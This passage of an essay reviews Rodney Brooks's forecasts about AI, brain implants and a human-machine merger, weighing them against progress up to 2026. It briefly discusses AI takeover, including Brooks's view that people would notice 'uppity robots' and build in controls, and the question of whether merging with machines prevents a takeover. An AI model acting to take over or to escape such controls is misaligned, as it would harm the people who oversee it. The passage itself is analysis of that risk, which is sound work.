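The science journalist John Horgan (2008) described the medical obstacles to a merger in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, which appeared in the same magazine issue as Brooks's essay but was aimed at Kurzweil and Vinge. He reported that brain specialists found talk of a merger naive. Electrodes had to be inserted through holes in the skull, which risked infection and brain damage, and they made a messier connection than most people realised. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman told him that a brain never responds to the same input with the same signals twice. Andrew Schwartz, who had trained monkeys to control robotic arms through brain implants, said that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories.

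Devices for hearing and movement have needed less understanding of the brain than Horgan's argument might suggest. A few dozen electrode sites can provide a sense of hearing, because the brain adapts to the signals it gets. Software can learn which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements, even if nobody has a theory of why. Jin reports that Neuralink trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals and made calibration several times faster. Horgan's objection still holds for the SAT implant and for telepathy, which would have to put knowledge or thoughts into a brain. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, an update published in Scientific American eight years after his original article, Horgan reported that neuroscientists still did not know how the brain encodes them.

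Brooks's argument is weakest on speed. A company that improves an AI model can copy it to every user at once. An implant needs a clinical trial, a regulator's approval, a surgeon and a willing patient, and upgrading to a better electrode may need a second operation. Vance remarks that Arbaugh, by going first, was getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. The first trials of brain-computer interfaces began in 1998, a year after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but no regulator approved one for general sale until 28 years later. Over the same period, AI went from playing chess to completing long pieces of work unaided.

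The number of people with these interfaces grew from 67 at the end of 2023 to about 150 in mid-2026, doubling roughly every two years. If that continued, a million people would have one in about 25 years and a billion in about 45. Two counts are a poor basis for a forecast, as Brooks's robot cart showed, and these devices are used to move cursors and gloves. But even on this generous projection, most people would not have an implant until the 2070s. Brooks thought AGI could take ten years or a hundred. Implants would become common soon enough if it took a hundred, but far too late if it took ten. His reassurance about a takeover therefore depends on his belief that AGI will come gradually.

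People could try to keep up with machines without surgery. Vinge observed in a 2008 essay that a well-trained person with a good computer can already look very smart, and AI models have since made that much truer. Such a person may well stay ahead of a machine working alone as long as human judgement adds something to the machine's work. This differs from the merger Brooks described because the AI stays outside the body and can run without its user, so there is still an "us" and a "them".

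### Who would be left to conquer

Merging with machines might let people keep pace, but some would refuse and others would be unable to afford it. Brooks expected cultures to differ, and in his exam example, children without an implant can barely compete. People who remained unenhanced could end up in the chipmunks' position, with enhanced people in place of the AI.

A blurred boundary between people and machines does not guarantee peace either. In the Salon interview, Brooks argued that people might one day owe robots better treatment. He compared the bias against robots to the way 19th-century Britons and many Americans denied personhood to Africans, and to Germany's treatment of Jews as non-persons. But in those cases both sides were human, and the stronger side still treated the other as a separate group to conquer or kill.

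Brooks's gradual timetable gave him another reason, independent of implants, not to expect a takeover. He told Salon that people would notice "uppity robots" along the way and put controls in them.

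## Brooks's skepticism before and after the talk

Brooks assumed slow progress when he predicted that people would have time to put controls into their robots. His reasons for doubting fast progress have changed over forty years. In the 1980s he doubted that a machine could become intelligent without a body. In 2007 and 2008 he doubted that the Singularity would be sudden. Since 2017 he has mostly doubted that human-level AI will arrive in the lifetime of anyone now working on it. He has never denied that machines could think. "Of course this is possible in principle," Brooks (2017) wrote, adding that he would not otherwise have gone into the field.

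### Robots without a map

Most roboticists of the early 1980s programmed their machines from the top down. A robot built a model of its surroundings in memory, used it to plan, and only then moved. This approach required complete control of the robot's environment, as Baker (2008) noted in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, because the model became wrong if someone moved a chair.

Brooks moved to MIT in 1984. His 1986 paper *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* introduced the "subsumption architecture", in which several simple behaviours run at once. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, a second makes it wander, and a third sends it towards places it detects in the distance. A higher layer can override a lower one, but if the higher layer fails, the lower ones keep working. The robot has no central model of the room because, in Brooks's slogan, "the world is its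 own best model". It can find a chair by looking for it. His six-legged robot Genghis ran on a few dozen simple programs operating in parallel, which Kurzweil wrote was enough for "animal-like behavior".

Other researchers were not easily persuaded. Brooks wrote an essay about the philosophy behind these robots. It also suggested building robot vacuum cleaners, and the Roomba later grew out of the same architecture. In *Peer Review*, Brooks quotes a referee who called the essay "an extended, wandering complaint". He pinned the review to his office door, removed the vacuum cleaner suggestion and kept submitting the essay until a journal published it in 1991 as *Intelligence Without Representation*.

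This work also gave Brooks a reason to doubt that computing power alone would produce intelligence. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he illustrated the problem with a program that contains the statement that every cat is a mammal. The program works just as well if a programmer replaces "cat" and "mammal" with "g0537" and "g0083", because only its human users connect the symbols to animals. A faster computer would draw more conclusions from the symbols, but the symbols would be no better connected to cats. Brooks thought a machine had to make that connection by perceiving the world.

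### The missing software

Brooks raised this doubt against Ray Kurzweil in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). The two agreed that computers would match the brain's raw computing power within a couple of decades, but Brooks objected that Kurzweil had not explained how to create the software. Kurzweil replied in his review of the book that the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, by working out how its neurons are organised and applying the same principles in a machine.

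Brooks also thought Kurzweil neglected the body and the "bath of neurotransmitters and hormones" in which the brain works. Kurzweil answered that these chemicals carry relatively little information and are easier to model than neurons. He thought a roboticist should know that engineers can build a body, and added that a virtual body in a virtual world might also work.

Brooks suggested that living things have some "juice" that machines lack, and Kurzweil complained that Brooks never quite said what it was. Kurzweil took it to mean undiscovered principles of biology, but he thought scientists already knew some of the relevant principles, such as massive parallelism, and would learn the rest from the brain.

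In 2017 Brooks gave a good reason to doubt that this would happen soon. Biologists had known the full wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for about thirty years. The worm has only 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, yet the project to simulate it from the bottom up was less than half finished.

Companies built today's AI by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed map of the brain or giving the networks hormones or a body. Brooks was right that Kurzweil lacked a recipe for the software, but Kurzweil was closer to the truth about how much computing power would matter.

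### Four abilities of children

In his 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Brooks wrote that he strongly suspected AI with human-like cognition and consciousness would not arrive before 2030. He named four abilities that any true AGI would need, and thought a machine might take 10 or 100 years to acquire them. He was already working towards two of them, a toddler's object recognition and a six-year-old's dexterity, when Spinney profiled him in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* around 2005.

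The range was so wide because Brooks thought some essential part of intelligence might not be computation. Vernor Vinge conceded in the same issue that this "could be a showstopper", but pointed out that the Singularity could also come from research on enhancing people, which does not depend on computation being the right model of thought.

Brooks described the abilities in more detail in 2018, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. He wanted people who had spent a long time with both the machine and children of the right age to compare the two. He did not want the abilities turned into tests, because he thought people would game them.

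| Ability | What Brooks had in mind | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a 2-year-old | Recognising an odd chair, or seeing that a rock will do as a seat | Largely reached for pictures |
| Language of a 4-year-old | Following a long conversation, including hypotheticals and nonsense | Far surpassed in writing, less certain in a noisy group |
| Dexterity of a 6-year-old | Tying shoelaces, using chopsticks, getting dressed | Not reached |
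| Social understanding of an 8-year-old | Knowing that other people can hold false beliefs | Reached in written tests, unproven in daily life |

Brooks's examples show how far object recognition has come. In 2017 he wrote that a system able to label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person could eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old could play. Any leading AI model can now answer both questions. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing alongside Brooks in 2008, proposed that a conscious machine should be able to describe a picture concisely, and said no machine came close. Models now do this routinely, which is strong evidence of progress in recognition, though few people would call it proof of consciousness.

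Brooks pointed out that a two-year-old who sees one drawing of a giraffe will recognise giraffes forever. Today's AI models can learn a new animal from one picture during a conversation, but this does not usually change the underlying model.

Brooks accepts that machines have become proficient in language, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he complains about their memory. He thinks a good companion would need something like human memory of past events, and probably a model that keeps updating. Chatbots that save notes about their users are a first step toward that kind of memory.

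Social understanding is harder to judge. In the standard test, a child watches someone see a toy in box A and leave the room. The experimenter then moves the toy to box B, and the child says where the person will look for it. Language models answer written versions correctly, but Brooks also meant noticing what the people around you want and helping without being asked. In 2018 he predicted that no robot before 2050 would understand people as a six-year-old does. Ten years earlier he had thought robots might have an eight-year-old's social understanding in ten years.

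Brooks has been right about dexterity so far. In January 2026 he reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while progress on hands with fingers had been very slow. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge of its humanoid rivals. But he also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which makers of humanoids call the machines overhyped.

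In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks forecast in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His explanation draws on a distinction he made in 1991 between *situated* and *embodied* robots. A situated robot responds to the world around it as things happen. An embodied robot also has a body whose actions affect what it senses. A talking robot face can be situated without being embodied in any useful sense, because it never has to push or lift anything. Brooks thinks today's training methods ignore or cancel out forces and inertia, and so produce "apps with legs and arms". This objection is in effect a late reply to Kurzweil's suggestion of virtual bodies.

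Intel co-founder Gordon Moore expected machines to be uneven in this way. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that people can manipulate their fingers and other parts of the body, and that he did not see how machines would match this, even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans".

### Longer dates

By 2017 Brooks no longer thought ten years was possible. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked him when computers would be as capable as the brain. He changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and conscious as humans, and answered "well over 100 years". He expected machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs in 50 to 100 years. In January 2018 he wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical skill. He admitted that he had made up the number, and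 apologised that it might be ten or more times too high. That July he expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. These estimates don't strictly contradict "not before 2030", but they grew longer just as neural networks began to succeed.

Brooks thought people were reading too much into that success. In his 2017 essay on seven common mistakes in predicting AI, he distinguished performance from competence. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you good directions, you can reasonably ask them how to pay for the bus. People make similar guesses about what machines can do, but these guesses were badly wrong for the narrow systems of the time. A program that beat the world champion at Go could do nothing else, nor could it handle even a small change in the rules.

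In the essay, Brooks also returned to Arthur C. Clarke's remark that people overestimate technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. He now credited it to Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, and illustrated it with GPS. The first satellites went up in 1978 to help the American military place bombs precisely, and the programme was nearly cancelled several times. GPS now helps synchronise the US electrical grid and guides seed planting.

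The example is a good one, but the remark can't be used to predict dates because it doesn't specify when the short term ends. Brooks observed that optimists and pessimists can each interpret it their own way. He was uncomfortable with another of Clarke's remarks, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Brooks, then 62, admitted that he should probably be wary of that saying.

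The merger of people and machines has almost disappeared from Brooks's later writing on AI. The 2017 essay mentions a direct neural connection to the internet only as something the newspaper reader in *Bicentennial Man* might have had, and none of his dated predictions concerns implants. In the 2017 survey, Kurzweil recommended merging with AI to keep it safe, while Brooks said he had no qualms because nobody could imagine the world a century ahead. To reassure readers, Brooks wrote in his essay that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which were stronger than they were and had desires of their own, without "a single theorem about horses". But horses were never cleverer than their riders, and the merger at least offered an answer to the problem of machines cleverer than people.

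### Marking his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, but for most he gave a "no earlier than" date, and for a few he wrote "not in my lifetime". In 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well, though he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

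His best-known successful prediction was that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already published. He says large language models fulfilled it, since they became the next big thing in 2023 and rest on a 2017 paper. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. His scoring is still generous, because language models are a form of deep learning, and his own scorecard describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers.

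The form of Brooks's predictions also favours him, because "no earlier than 2028" counts as correct even if the event happens in 2060 or never. He seems aware of this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he expects to mark two forecasts about people on Mars as "not wrong", though he now thinks both dates were wildly optimistic.

In the same post, from July 2026, he marked two robot predictions as correct 18 months early. One was that no robot able to help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would be in use before 2028. The other concerned robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either kind of robot. Brooks knows how difficult houses are for robots, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. He regretted being right about elder care, because he expects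 most people now aged 40 to 65 to find no care workers when they need them.

Self-driving taxis are a harder case. Brooks predicted that no driverless service would pick people up and drop them off at arbitrary places in a major American city before 2032. Waymo's cars now come close to doing this. Brooks replies that they depend on people working remotely. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. The outage shows that the cars still need human help, but passengers would reasonably call them driverless because nobody is at the wheel.

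### Language models and steam engines

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, Brooks thought AI was "still back in phlogiston land", according to New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022). Early chemists wrongly believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston.

Progress has since overtaken several of Brooks's claims. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. AI models now write and correct programs much longer than a page. In 2018 he said there would be no general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things, and predicted separate solutions to separate problems "for a long, long time". But a single model can now write code, translate, discuss a photograph and prove new mathematical results. It still falls short of AGI by Brooks's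 four abilities, since it can't tie a shoelace, but it is much more general than he expected and became so without a body.

One of Brooks's replies is that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be true. When he first used ChatGPT to adapt software for Apple's M1 chip, its detailed instructions relied on functions that did not exist. He thinks the important work now is to build mechanisms around the models that keep them in check. He calls the recent coding assistants "real progress" but considers their field narrow. The complaint about invented answers was fair, and still is in many uses, but it is weaker in programming and mathematics, where people can run the code or have a computer check the proof.

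He has also stressed the difference between what AI can do and whom it will replace. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying we are "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. Programmers and scientists still have jobs, but this is weak evidence of how capable the machines are, because a machine can do much of a person's work before any employer reorganises around it.

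In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks explained why progress feels so fast. A research idea takes decades to mature, and then a "gold rush" begins, with major improvements every six months or so. Adoption is slower, even for software. Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, did not win over Microsoft until 2012. Slow adoption has been the most consistent part of Brooks's argument, but it is not evidence of how far the gold rush will go.

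He took up that question in November, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*. He granted that neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, were having "tremendous success after success". But he compared them to steam power, which repeatedly transformed the world from 1712 until about 1900 and then proved the wrong technology for aeroplanes and rockets. He wrote that current methods may also reach their limits, and that nobody knows when.

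Brooks used to be surer about the limits of existing AI methods. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, he compared deep learning to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. He said aeroplanes would change the world, but wrote of the Moon that "we are not going to fly there on winged aircraft". By November 2026 he was asking how far current methods could go and answering, "We do not know."

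A reader called Yann had brought up the steam engine in 2018, in the comments on Brooks's predictions. Brooks had forecast press stories declaring the era of deep learning over. Yann replied that deep learning is like heat engines in general, which outlived the steam engine. Brooks answered that he expected only the hype to burst and the techniques to last. In Brooks's own comparison with steam, people kept finding important new uses for steam for nearly 190 years, while today's learning methods have a history of about 80. If these methods last as long, researchers have another century in which to reach AGI with them.
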